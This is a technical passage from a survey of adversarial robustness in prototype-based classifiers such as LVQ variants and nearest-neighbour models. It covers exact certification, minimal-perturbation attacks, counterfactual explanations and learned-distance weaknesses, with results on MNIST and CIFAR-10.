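| ℓ1 | 1 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 1/784 ≈ 0.0013 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 28 allows for an attacker who changes every pixel by the same amount. A Euclidean margin of 1.58, the size in the tests above, guarantees only 0.056 in ℓ∞. An image needs a Euclidean margin of 2.8 to be certified at ℓ∞ size 0.1.

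An ℓ∞ margin keeps its numerical value when converted to another norm, as the bottom row shows, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. An ℓ∞ margin of 0.3 protects against changing every pixel by just under 0.3, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of almost 8.4. After conversion to ℓ2, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.3, because an attacker might put the whole length into a single pixel.

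Saralajew and colleagues applied the conversion to their Euclidean models. On MNIST at ℓ∞ size 0.1, it certified only 2.9 per cent of the test images for GLVQ and none for GTLVQ. Attacks left GLVQ with 81.6 per cent accuracy and GTLVQ with 86.0 per cent. Voráček and Hein's exact method puts GLVQ's robust accuracy at 80.9 per cent, close to the attack result. The converted certificate therefore misses almost all of GLVQ's robustness in this norm. It combines the loose Euclidean margin with a worst-case direction that may have little to do with where the boundary is.

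The conversion did better on CIFAR-10, where researchers test much smaller perturbations. The images have 3,072 features, so the conversion factor is about 55, but the ℓ∞ perturbation size was only 2/255, so a Euclidean margin of 0.43 is enough for a certificate. The GLVQ model had certificates for 25.5 per cent of the images, and its accuracy was 48.6 per cent on clean images and 35.6 per cent under attack.

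## Finding the smallest change that evades a prototype classifier

The hypothesis margin is quick to compute because it depends on only two distances, but for the same reason it can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. With Euclidean distance, the borders between prototypes are flat, so a tester can calculate the smallest successful perturbation exactly. This takes about half a second per image on average for a model with thousands of prototypes.

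### The distance to a flat border

Let wᵢ be a prototype of the correct class and wⱼ a prototype of another class. A changed input x + δ is on the border between them when

‖x + δ − wⱼ‖² = ‖x + δ − wᵢ‖².

If both sides are multiplied out, ‖δ‖² appears on each side and cancels, which leaves

δ·(wⱼ − wᵢ) = (‖x − wⱼ‖² − ‖x − wᵢ‖²) / 2.

This equation is linear in δ, so it describes a plane (a hyperplane in higher dimensions). The shortest δ that satisfies it points along wⱼ − wᵢ and has length

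(‖x − wⱼ‖² − ‖x − wᵢ‖²) / (2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

In the second case of the earlier example, the input is at (0, 0), the correct prototype at (0, 1) and the wrong one at (3, 0). The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the prototypes are √10 apart. The boundary is therefore 8/(2√10) ≈ 1.26 from the input, whereas the margin guarantees only a distance of at least 1.

If the attacker's limit is in another norm, only the denominator changes. Voráček and Hein show that the dual norm of wᵢ − wⱼ replaces its Euclidean length. In the example, the attacker needs a change of at least 8/(2 × 3) ≈ 1.33 in the ℓ1 norm and 8/(2 × 4) = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Converting the margin with Hölder's inequality guarantees only 1 and 0.71, respectively.

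The same cancellation works for GMLVQ if all prototypes share one matrix Ω. The numerator contains the squared learned distances, and the denominator becomes 2‖ΩᵀΩ(wᵢ − wⱼ)‖. The result is the length of δ, the change to the input, whereas GMLVQ's hypothesis margin only bounds the length of Ωδ. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) bases its training algorithm on a lower bound on the smallest evading change for nearest-neighbour classifiers that use this kind of learned distance.

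### Several prototypes in a class

Suppose the correct class has a second prototype at (0, −1). The closest point on the first plane is (1.2, −0.4), which is 1.84 from the wrong prototype but only 1.34 from the new one, so an input there keeps its label. The attacker therefore has to cross both planes, and the nearest point where she can do so is (1.33, 0), where they intersect.

Earlier attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers avoided this complication by moving the input straight towards an example of another class. One study claimed that the smallest perturbation must lie on such a line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is false, and that the perturbation found along the line can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. For example, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), an input at (0, 30) is 2 away from the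 boundary, but an attacker who moves it straight towards the wrong prototype must move it 15.1 to reach the boundary.

Wang and colleagues instead solve one problem for each wrong prototype wⱼ:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to δ·(wⱼ − wᵢ) ≥ (‖x − wⱼ‖² − ‖x − wᵢ‖²) / 2 for every correct prototype wᵢ.

Each condition requires the changed input to lie on the far side of one plane. The conditions leave out the prototypes of other wrong classes because the attacker succeeds with any wrong label. The smallest successful perturbation is the shortest solution over all wrong-class prototypes.

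A problem of this form is a convex quadratic program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The corresponding problem for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, or for ensembles of decision trees, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Each program also has a dual, a companion problem that assigns each plane a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The perturbation is the sum of λᵢ(wⱼ − wᵢ). Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the program's minimum, and the best choice gives the minimum itself. In the example, the best multipliers are 2/9 for each of the two correct prototypes, and they produce the perturbation (1.33, 0). If only one multiplier can be nonzero, the dual gives the distance to a single plane.

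A solver can therefore stop early and still return a useful result. Any δ that meets the conditions for one wrong prototype is a successful attack, and any set of multipliers for all the wrong prototypes yields a certificate.

### From 54,000 programs to three

Wang and colleagues applied this to one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, in which every training image is a prototype. MNIST requires about 54,000 programs per test image, one for each wrong-class training image. They sort these images by distance from the input and solve the nearest image's program first. The solution is a successful attack, so they can skip every program whose lower bound exceeds the length of the shortest attack found so far. This left an average of 2.53 programs per test image, compared with 25.49 without the sorting.

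The programs are also easier to solve than their size suggests. In a sample of 100, only about 50 of some 7,600 multipliers were nonzero at the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore start with all multipliers at zero and adjust one at a time. On a tenth of the training data, this was over 60 times faster than standard solvers.

The exact answer makes it possible to measure how good other attacks are. The table gives results for 100 correctly classified MNIST images.

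| Method | Mean length of perturbation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from distances to planes | 1.37 | 102 s |
| Exact minimum | 1.49 | 178 s |
| Programs for the ten nearest wrong images only | 1.49 | 108 s |
| Attack on a smoothed version of the classifier | 1.62 | 164 s |
| Straight line to a wrong image, best of ten | 1.76 | 512 s |
| Straight line to the mean of a wrong class | 4.56 | 41 s |

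Every attack in the table evaded the classifier on every image, so success rates alone would not have shown that some attacks made larger changes than necessary. A tester who knew only the attack in the last row would have estimated the distance to the boundary at three times its true value.

The exact method depends on a single nearest point deciding the label. If the K nearest points vote instead, the attacker can win the vote with many different combinations of points, and the number of optimisation programs grows too fast to solve them all. The size of the smallest perturbation can still be bounded, though less tightly. For a classifier that separates the digits 0 and 8, the mean smallest perturbation is between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, and between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

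### Certifying one image

Voráček and Hein adapted the method to learned prototypes. Their algorithm first tries the calculation that needs the least compute. In the example below, the input is at (0, 0), the prototypes with the correct label are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those with a wrong label are at (3, 0) and (−5, 0).

1. Find the correct prototype nearest to the input. Here two are equally near, so take (0, 1).
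2. Compute the distance to the plane between this prototype and each wrong one. This gives 1.26 for (3, 0) and 2.35 for (−5, 0). The smaller number is a certificate.
3. Take the closest point on the nearer plane, (1.2, −0.4), and check whether any other correct prototype is closer to it than the wrong prototype is. If none is, the point is a successful attack of exactly the certified length, and the calculation is finished. Here (0, −1) is closer, so it continues.
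4. Solve the quadratic program for the wrong prototype that gave the smallest distance. The result is a successful attack of length 1.33.
5. Go through the other wrong prototypes. Skip each one whose plane is farther away than the best attack so far, and solve the program for the rest. The plane for (−5, 0) is 2.35 away, so no program remains and the answer is 1.33.

The certificate in step 2 takes about as many operations to compute as the hypothesis margin, and Voráček and Hein prove that it is never smaller than that margin. They tested the algorithm on their own MNIST model with 400 prototypes per digit. Step 3 settled 33 per cent of the correctly classified images, and the others needed an average of 1.77 of the 3,600 possible programs. Exact certification took 0.49 seconds per image. On the CIFAR-10 model that Saralajew and colleagues had trained with GLVQ, step 3 settled 73 per cent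 of the images, and exact certification took 0.25 seconds per image.

### Pixels darker than black

The closest point on a plane may not be a legal image. For example, an image of two black pixels gives the input (0, 0). Suppose the correct prototype is (0.2, 0.8) and the wrong one is (1, 0). The plane between them is 0.14 from the input, but its closest point is (0.1, −0.1), and a pixel can't have a brightness of −0.1. The smallest legal change that reaches the plane raises the first pixel to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0, so the certificate can grow from 0.14 to 0.2.

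Saralajew and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ignored this restriction. Voráček and Hein add it to the program, which remains convex. The restriction should matter most on datasets such as MNIST, where most of each image is black background that an attacker can only lighten.

### Other distances

All these calculations rely on the flat borders that Euclidean distance produces. Voráček and Hein worked out what happens with other distances when pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

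| Classifier's distance | Attacker limited in ℓ1 | Attacker limited in ℓ2 | Attacker limited in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard, even for two prototypes | NP-hard, even for two prototypes | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard, but with a fast lower bound | NP-hard, but with a fast lower bound | NP-hard, but with a fast lower bound |

Under ℓ1 distance, changing a pixel partway may gain the attacker nothing. Suppose a pixel is at 0, and its value is 0.5 in the correct prototype and 0.6 in the wrong one. Raising it to 0.5 brings the image equally closer to both prototypes, and only the last 0.1 helps her. With a limit on the total change, she has to choose which pixels to change all the way. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. An attacker limited in ℓ∞ doesn't have to choose, because she can change every pixel by the full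 amount allowed.

The ℓ∞ distance between an input and a prototype is large if even one pixel differs greatly. To move the input away from every prototype of the correct class, the attacker needs at least one such pixel for each prototype. Choosing which pixel to use for each prototype is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Finding the smallest change is easy when there is only one prototype of the correct class and one of a wrong class, and Voráček and Hein use the solutions for such pairs as lower bounds for the full classifier.

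A Euclidean model is the only one of the three that a tester can certify exactly against all three kinds of attacker. Voráček and Hein did this for Saralajew and colleagues' Euclidean GLVQ model on MNIST. Its robust accuracy is 94.2 per cent against ℓ1 changes of size 1, 93.2 per cent against ℓ2 changes of size 0.3, and 80.9 per cent against ℓ∞ changes of size 0.1. It is still 80.9 per cent when the attacker can choose any of the three for each image.

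### How much the margin missed

At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.58, the hypothesis margin certified only 34.4 per cent of the test images for the Euclidean GLVQ model, about half the exact figure of 67.1 per cent. The margin is even looser for Voráček and Hein's model with 4,000 prototypes. The table gives averages over the MNIST test set.

| Method | Mean certified Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
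| Distances to planes | 1.86 |
| Distances to planes, pixels between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact minimum | 1.99 |

Computing the bounds in the third row took 33 seconds for all 10,000 test images, about a hundredth of the time needed for the exact values. The bounds are close enough to the exact minimum that a designer would usually need the full calculation only to settle borderline cases.

The margin probably does badly here because this model was not trained to make it large. Two prototypes can move towards each other without moving the border between them. In the toy case, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the input (0, 3) has a margin of 1. If the prototypes move to (1.9, 0) and (2.1, 0), the border is still 2 away from the input, but the margin falls to 0.06. A small hypothesis margin is therefore poor evidence that a Euclidean model is fragile.

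The better bound helped less for models that use ℓ∞ distance, because their margin was already nearly exact. For the ℓ∞ GLVQ model at perturbation size 0.3, it raised the certified accuracy from 79.4 to 80.8 per cent. AutoAttack lowered the empirical robust accuracy from 83.6 to 81.0 per cent, so most of the remaining gap between the two figures had come from a weak attack.

### Training on the tighter bound

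Because the distance to a plane has a simple formula, a designer can use it in training. For a correctly classified example x, let ρ(x) be the lower bound of Wang and colleagues: for each wrong prototype, take the largest distance to a plane between it and a correct prototype, then take the smallest of these over all the wrong prototypes. Voráček and Hein adjust the prototypes to maximise the average of

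min(ρ(x), R)

over the training examples. The cap R stops the model from giving a few examples a huge margin at the expense of many others. If three examples have bounds of 0.5, 1 and 3 and the cap is 2, they contribute 0.5, 1 and 2, and moving the third even farther from the boundary gains nothing. For a misclassified example, ρ(x) becomes negative and measures roughly how far the example is from the correct side, so these examples also influence training.

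For correctly classified examples, this average equals the area under a plot of the share of examples certified at each perturbation size from 0 to R.

On MNIST, the new objective improved both kinds of accuracy. The table shows exact Euclidean robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Unmodified | Size 1.5 | Size 1.58 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on distances to planes | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
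| GLVQ | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| One nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |

Some of the gain over GLVQ may come from having more prototypes, 400 per digit compared with 256. The nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate than GLVQ on unmodified digits, but it is much less robust than either model despite storing far more points, so learning the prototypes clearly helped.

The new model did not outperform GLVQ in every test. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly better at small perturbation sizes but worse at 0.25 (36.4 per cent against 37.9), even though it had 800 prototypes per class to GLVQ's 128. With ℓ∞ distance on MNIST, the new objective gave lower certified accuracy at size 0.3 (78.7 per cent against 80.8) but higher at 0.4 (65.6 against 61.3).

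### Attacks as explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different, specified decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 500 dollars more a month and did not have a second credit card. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, find such changes with almost the same program that Wang and colleagues use for attacks.

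The person asking wants a particular outcome, so the changed input must be closer to a prototype of the requested class than to any prototype of another class. Artelt and Hammer also require a small gap between the distances so that the result does not lie exactly on the border. They usually minimise a weighted sum of absolute changes, which favours explanations that change few features and turns the quadratic program into a linear one. The method also covers GMLVQ, but if each prototype has its own matrix, the borders curve and the problem becomes NP-hard in general, so Artelt and Hammer solve it approximately.

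They compared their method with two general-purpose search algorithms on three small datasets. For a GMLVQ model of handwritten digits, reduced to ten features, their counterfactuals had a mean ℓ1 size of 4.40, compared with 11.63 and 21.34 for the two searches. A robustness test based on either search would have greatly overstated the change needed to evade the model.

Extra conditions are easy to add. A bank can fix features that an applicant cannot change, and a security tester can use the same device to describe what an attacker is able to do. The rule that an attacker may only add keywords to a PDF file, for instance, becomes the condition that no entry of δ is negative. (Requiring whole numbers of keywords would make the problem harder.)

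Artelt and Hammer use such a condition to make a counterfactual more plausible. Their model classified a house as worth at least 160,000 dollars, and they searched for a change that would move it to the cheaper class. The first counterfactual had a second floor five times the size of the ground floor. After they required the second floor to be no larger than the ground floor, the program returned a house with both floors larger than before and nearly twice the living area. This change satisfies every stated condition, but extra space is hard to accept as a reason for a lower price, so the result looks more like an evasion of the model than an explanation of house prices.

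*Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022) extends the approach to classifiers that can decline to label an input, and computes explanations of why they declined. It does not establish whether people find these explanations useful, which would require a user study.

In *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026) propose three points that can be found without solving an optimisation program. The points lie on the plane between p⁺, the prototype nearest the input, and p⁻, the nearest prototype of the desired class. The table applies their formulas to the input (0, 0), with p⁺ at (0, 1) and p⁻ at (3, 0).

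| Construction | Counterfactual | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| Closest point on the plane | (1.2, −0.4) | 1.26 |
| Straight line from the input towards p⁻ | (1.33, 0) | 1.33 |
| Midpoint between p⁺ and p⁻ | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 |

The straight line uses what the model has learned about the desired class. The midpoint does not depend on the exact input, which may help if the data are noisy. The published formula for the midpoint adds p⁺ one time too many. In this example it would give (1.5, 1.5), which is still on the original side of the plane.

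These constructions ignore all other prototypes, so Kaden and colleagues advise checking that the model assigns the desired label to the result. With a second correct prototype at (0, −1), the closest point on the plane would fail this check. They illustrate the three constructions on two MNIST digits and find that the resulting images differ greatly, but do not measure which construction explains the model best.

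Kaden and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from attacks by their purpose and by how the change is measured. An attacker wants the model's label to differ from the input's true class, and she measures her changes by what people would notice. A counterfactual is meant to show where the model's decision changes, so they argue that its size should be measured with the model's own distance.

For a model with Euclidean distance and an attacker limited in the ℓ2 norm, the two measures coincide. The smallest counterfactual across all other classes is therefore also the best possible attack on a correctly classified input, provided that the input's true class stays the same. An organisation that explains each decision with such a counterfactual also reveals how to evade the classifier. For GMLVQ the two measures can differ greatly, because the smallest change according to the learned distance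 ‖Ωδ‖ may be a large change to the input, while a much smaller change in another direction also crosses the boundary.

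## Attack tests on LVQ and the weakness of learned distances

In 2019, before anyone had calculated exact results for LVQ models, Saralajew and colleagues attacked these models to test their reputation for robustness. GLVQ and GTLVQ did well against some kinds of perturbation. GMLVQ, which learns its own distance, was far easier to evade than either.

### Nine attacks on eight models

The researchers trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images and attacked all 10,000 test images. They built two versions of each LVQ model, one with a single prototype per class and one with enough prototypes to reach about a million parameters. They compared these with a plain convolutional network (the usual type of deep network for images) and the Madry network, which Aleksander Mądry's group had trained adversarially against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3.

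Five of the nine attacks use the model's gradients. FGSM and FGM take a single step, BIM and MIM take many small ones, and DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image to where the boundary would be under that approximation. The other four use only the model's outputs. One blurs the image and another adds salt-and-pepper noise. The Boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary in small steps towards the original. Pointwise starts from a noisy, misclassified image and resets as many pixels as it can to their original values.

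No single attack is best on every image, so the study also reports a worst-case score. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of length 1.2 and 2.0 for two images, and another finds 1.8 and 1.3. With a limit of 1.5, each attack alone succeeds on one image, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on both. The worst-case score uses the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image, and counts images the model already misclassifies as zero. The table gives the percentage of images on which every attack in that norm failed within the limit.

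| Model | Prototypes per class | Unmodified | ℓ0, 12 pixels | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 99 | 73 | 50 | 0 |
| Madry network | – | 99 | 1 | 52 | 93 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95 | 79 | 68 | 5 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95 | 80 | 68 | 3 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97 | 85 | 77 | 4 |

In the ℓ2 norm, the larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models were clearly more robust than both networks. Even GLVQ with one prototype per class was roughly as robust as the networks, although it misclassified 17 per cent of the digits before any attack.

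The ranking reverses in the ℓ∞ norm, where the limit of 0.3 is the perturbation size the Madry network was trained to resist. Among the other models, the median successful perturbation was 0.12 for the plain network and 0.19 for the larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models. The LVQ models therefore required changes about 60 per cent larger, but scores at the limit barely show this because nearly all of those changes were still below 0.3. All the LVQ models here started from Euclidean distance, whereas the later GLVQ model with ℓ∞ distance is certified robust on about 80 per cent of images at size 0.3, so prototypes as such are not the cause of the low scores.

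### Few pixels, many prototypes

In the ℓ0 norm, half of the successful attacks on the Madry network needed to change no more than about four pixels, compared with 19 for the plain network and 35 for the larger GTLVQ model. Adversarial training prepared the Madry network for small changes to every pixel, but turning a black pixel white is a much bigger change than any it trained on.

The geometry of Euclidean prototypes suggests why they resist such attacks. If an attacker changes one pixel by an amount a, the difference d⁺² − d⁻² changes by

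2a(w⁻ − w⁺),

where w⁺ and w⁻ here stand for the two prototypes' values at that pixel. If both prototypes are valid images, this is at most 2. An image whose squared distances differ by 30 therefore cannot change its label until the attacker has altered at least 15 pixels. Deep networks have no comparable built-in limit on the influence of one pixel.

More prototypes raised nearly every score, which Saralajew and colleagues take as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a misclassified image counts as already evaded. But robustness also improved among the images that GLVQ labelled correctly, of which about 59 per cent withstood the ℓ2 attacks with one prototype per class and 72 per cent with 128. GTLVQ gained less, probably because a single flat subspace already describes most of the variation within a digit. Storing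 more points does not always improve robustness, however. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training image and is less robust than the larger GLVQ models.

### Blends of two digits

Many of the images that fooled GLVQ and GTLVQ looked like blends of the original digit and another digit. To evade GLVQ on a picture of a four, the Pointwise attack added the horizontal bar of a two. To evade GTLVQ, it closed the top of the four to form the ring of a nine. The images that fooled the plain network and GMLVQ looked more like the original digit with noise.

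For GLVQ, the blends follow from the gradient. The attacker wants to raise d⁺² − d⁻², whose gradient with respect to the input is 2(w⁻ − w⁺), where w⁺ and w⁻ are now the whole prototypes. Each step adds some of the wrong prototype to the image and subtracts some of the correct one, so the perturbation looks like digits if the prototypes do.

People can notice such an attack more easily, and a strong enough blend may no longer have a clear correct label. The study shows one randomly chosen example of each digit and did not ask people to judge the images, so it does not establish how often this happens.

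### Default settings and a suspicious gap

The researchers ran every attack with the default settings of the attack library Foolbox. Tuning the settings to each model might have produced smaller successful perturbations. Some of the attacks were plainly weak. Against the larger GLVQ and GTLVQ models, FGM found no successful perturbation of any size on more than half of the images, while BIM usually succeeded with a perturbation of length little more than 2.

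For GLVQ, the worst-case score nevertheless seems close to the true value. The attacks left the 128-prototype model with 68 per cent accuracy at size 1.5, and Voráček and Hein later calculated an exact 69.7 per cent for a similar model with 256 prototypes per class. A comparison of individual attacks at ℓ2 size 1.5 shows that the Madry network's scores are less trustworthy.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Plain network | Madry network | GLVQ, 128 | GTLVQ, 10 |
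|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | yes | 50 | 94 | 68 | 77 |
| DeepFool | yes | 70 | 94 | 73 | 81 |
| Boundary | no | 76 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. This held for the plain network and the two LVQ models, but against the Madry network the gradient attacks almost always failed where the Boundary attack often succeeded, which is a typical symptom of gradient masking. Earlier researchers had looked for masking in this network and found no concrete evidence of it. The network's figure of 52 per cent comes almost entirely from one attack, and a better attack without gradients could lower it further, which would widen GLVQ's lead in the ℓ2 norm.

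That lead is weaker evidence about networks in general, because the Madry network was trained for a different norm. The study also used a single dataset of small, centred digits, on which even one prototype per class can reach 95 per cent accuracy.

### AutoAttack in 2024

In 2024 Saralajew and colleagues attacked GLVQ and GTLVQ again, this time with AutoAttack. They gave each model two prototypes per class and compared them with RBF networks, which add up weighted similarities to 20 learned centres and are trained with cross-entropy. The table shows ℓ2 robust accuracy on MNIST in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

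| Model | Unmodified | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 44.6 |
| RBF network | 92.2 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 29.9 |
| GTLVQ | 94.1 | 89.2 | 81.4 | 67.8 |
| RBF network with tangent distance | 97.8 | 92.9 | 80.0 | 48.0 |

GTLVQ's result under the stronger attacks agrees well with its 2019 scores of 68 per cent with one prototype per class and 77 per cent with ten, measured at the slightly smaller perturbation size of 1.5.

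The RBF networks were more accurate on unmodified digits and under small perturbations, but this advantage disappeared as the perturbations grew. RSLVQ, which also trains with cross-entropy, had shown the same pattern more strongly. The tangent distance of GTLVQ helped both kinds of model. Saralajew and colleagues say they cannot explain why models with no training for robustness, such as the RBF networks, do so well.

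### Why GMLVQ fails

The 2024 test left out GMLVQ, which had the most striking result in 2019. With one prototype per class, GMLVQ was 88 per cent accurate on unmodified digits and GLVQ was 83 per cent accurate, but under ℓ2 attacks GMLVQ's accuracy fell to 3 per cent and GLVQ's to 49 per cent. The median successful perturbation had a length of about 0.5. Both models train with the same loss and enlarge the same kind of margin, but GMLVQ measures the margin after applying the matrix Ω.

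Suppose Ω multiplies feature 1 by 10 and feature 2 by 0. The input and the correct prototype are both at (0, 0), and the wrong prototype is at (0.2, 5). The learned distance to the wrong prototype is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the hypothesis margin is 1. But an attacker only has to raise feature 1 by 0.1 to put the input halfway between the prototypes in the learned distance. With plain Euclidean distance, the wrong prototype is about 5 away, and the attacker would have to move the input by about 2.5.

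Ω does harm here because it treats the features unequally, ignoring the one on which the two prototypes differ most. The factor of 10 is harmless by itself. If Ω multiplied both features by 10, every distance would grow tenfold and the borders would be the same as under Euclidean distance.

Training can encourage this. Suppose feature 2 varies a lot within each class, and move the input to (0, 2). The squared Euclidean distances are now 4 and 9.04, which gives a GLVQ loss of

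(4 − 9.04) / (4 + 9.04) ≈ −0.39.

With the learned distance, d⁺ is 0 and the loss is −1, the best possible value. Ignoring the noisy feature improves the loss but reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.50 to 0.1. Saralajew and colleagues call this tendency oversimplification. Collapsing some directions removes variation within classes, which helps a model generalise, but it leaves the decision dependent on the few directions that remain.

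GTLVQ is robust even though it also ignores some directions, those along its subspaces. In the 2019 test these subspaces had only 12 dimensions, so differences along the other 772 of the 784 directions still counted in full. The distance from an input to such a subspace can't change by more than the input moves. GMLVQ's matrix has no such restriction and can shrink almost every direction relative to a few.

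### The largest stretch of the matrix

A GMLVQ margin can still provide a certificate for the original features. Let s be the largest factor by which Ω stretches any vector, which mathematicians call its spectral norm or largest singular value. By the margin theorem, the label cannot change while ‖Ωδ‖ is smaller than the margin h. Because ‖Ωδ‖ is at most s‖δ‖, any perturbation that changes the label must satisfy

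‖δ‖ ≥ h / s.

In the example, the learned margin h is 1 and the stretch s is 10, so the bound h/s is 0.1, which is exact in this case. Multiplying Ω by a constant scales h and s equally, so the bound doesn't change. The size of a learned margin is therefore meaningful only relative to the stretch.

The bound can also be far too low. Suppose Ω multiplies feature 1 by 10 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, with the input and the correct prototype at (0, 0) and the wrong prototype at (0, 4). The margin is 2 and the bound is 0.2, but the actual distance to the boundary is 2 because the prototypes differ only in the feature that Ω does not stretch. The exact formula for the distance to a flat boundary accounts for direction and gives the correct distance in both examples.

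Saralajew and colleagues suggested in 2020 that standard tests may make GMLVQ look weaker than it is, because the model's own guarantee covers ‖Ωδ‖. But few real attackers would face a limit on ‖Ωδ‖. Such a limit would restrict changes most in the features the model relies on most, and not at all in the features it ignores.

### Relevance weights and their price

Many users choose GMLVQ because it treats features unequally. The diagonal entries of ΩᵀΩ show how much weight each feature has in the learned distance. In the example they are 100 and 0, so a user can see that only feature 1 counts. Saralajew and colleagues mention that medical researchers have used such weights to identify the biomarkers that indicate whether an adrenal tumour is malignant.

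A designer could remove the weakness by making Ω stretch every direction equally, but this would make all the weights the same and turn GMLVQ back into GLVQ. Milder versions penalise only the collapse of directions. If Ω stretches no direction by more than s or less than t, and the boundary is at distance H under Ω, the Euclidean distance to the boundary lies between H/s and H/t. The closer s and t are, the less misleading the learned distance can be. Saralajew and colleagues suggested an existing penalty that pushes the eigenvalues of the mapping towards a uniform distribution, but it involves the derivative of a determinant, and the calculation was too unstable for them to train a suitable model on MNIST.

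A model becomes easier to evade when the matrix discards a measurement that separates the classes widely but noisily. Relevance weights can discard measurements that do not differ between the classes without making the model easier to evade. If the two prototypes in the example had the same value for feature 2, the border would be 0.1 away under either distance.

### Learning a distance that resists attacks

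*Provably Robust Metric Learning* shows that the weakness extends beyond GMLVQ and the attacks of 2019. The study tested nearest-neighbour classifiers with learned distances of the same form as GMLVQ's, for which it could calculate the smallest successful perturbation exactly. Among the established methods, LMNN pulls each example towards its nearest neighbours of the same class and pushes other classes beyond a margin, while NCA maximises a smoothed version of nearest-neighbour accuracy.

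The paper's own method, ARML, uses the distance to the boundary instead. For each training example, it randomly picks a nearby example of the same class and one of another class. It computes the training example's distance to the boundary between them with the exact formula, then adjusts the matrix to increase that distance. In the noisy example above, Euclidean distance (0.50) would score better than the collapsed matrix (0.1) under ARML, whereas it scores worse under the GLVQ loss.

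The table shows exact ℓ2 robust accuracy in per cent, converted from the paper's error rates. Splice contains DNA sequences, Pendigits contains the pen movements of people writing digits, and Satimage contains satellite measurements.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unmodified | 96.7 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 35.9 | 91.1 |
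| MNIST, 1.5 | 47.9 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 54.5 |
| Pendigits, unmodified | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Pendigits, 0.2 | 65.3 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 65.6 |
| Satimage, unmodified | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Satimage, 0.15 | 35.8 | 29.0 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Splice, unmodified | 68.0 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| Splice, 0.3 | 20.0 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 47.4 |

On MNIST, LMNN is about as accurate as Euclidean distance without an attack, but its accuracy collapses under attack, much as GMLVQ's did. The exception is Splice, where Euclidean distance classifies the sequences badly even without an attack, and every learned distance in the table is both more accurate and more robust. A learned distance can therefore improve security when the original features are a poor guide to the class.

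ARML was the most robust method on all six datasets, with little or no drop in accuracy. Its advantage over Euclidean distance was sometimes tiny, as on Pendigits. Much of its benefit therefore comes from avoiding the loss of robustness that other learned distances cause. Its formula uses only the matrix and two stored points, so it would work just as well with GMLVQ's prototypes, but the study tested it only on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

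Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, keep an existing method such as LMNN and add a penalty to its loss. If r is the distance from a correctly placed training example to the border between two of its neighbours, the penalty is

max(0, τ² − r²),

so it affects only examples closer to the border than a chosen distance τ. Designers often compress data to fewer features before learning a distance, and the method can still measure r in the original features, where the attacker makes her changes.

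On a small subset of MNIST, the penalty raised the average distance to the border from 0.153 to 0.223 and accuracy from 90.6 to 91.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tested ten small tabular datasets with random noise instead of attacks. Under strong noise, LMNN with the penalty was more accurate than plain LMNN on all ten, with accuracy on a breast cancer dataset rising from 92.0 to 96.1 per cent. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack because it rarely points towards the border. With 784 features, a random perturbation typically moves a point by only about 1/28 of its length in any given direction. The larger distances to the border are therefore better evidence of security than the noise results.

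### Tables, malware and the cost of a change

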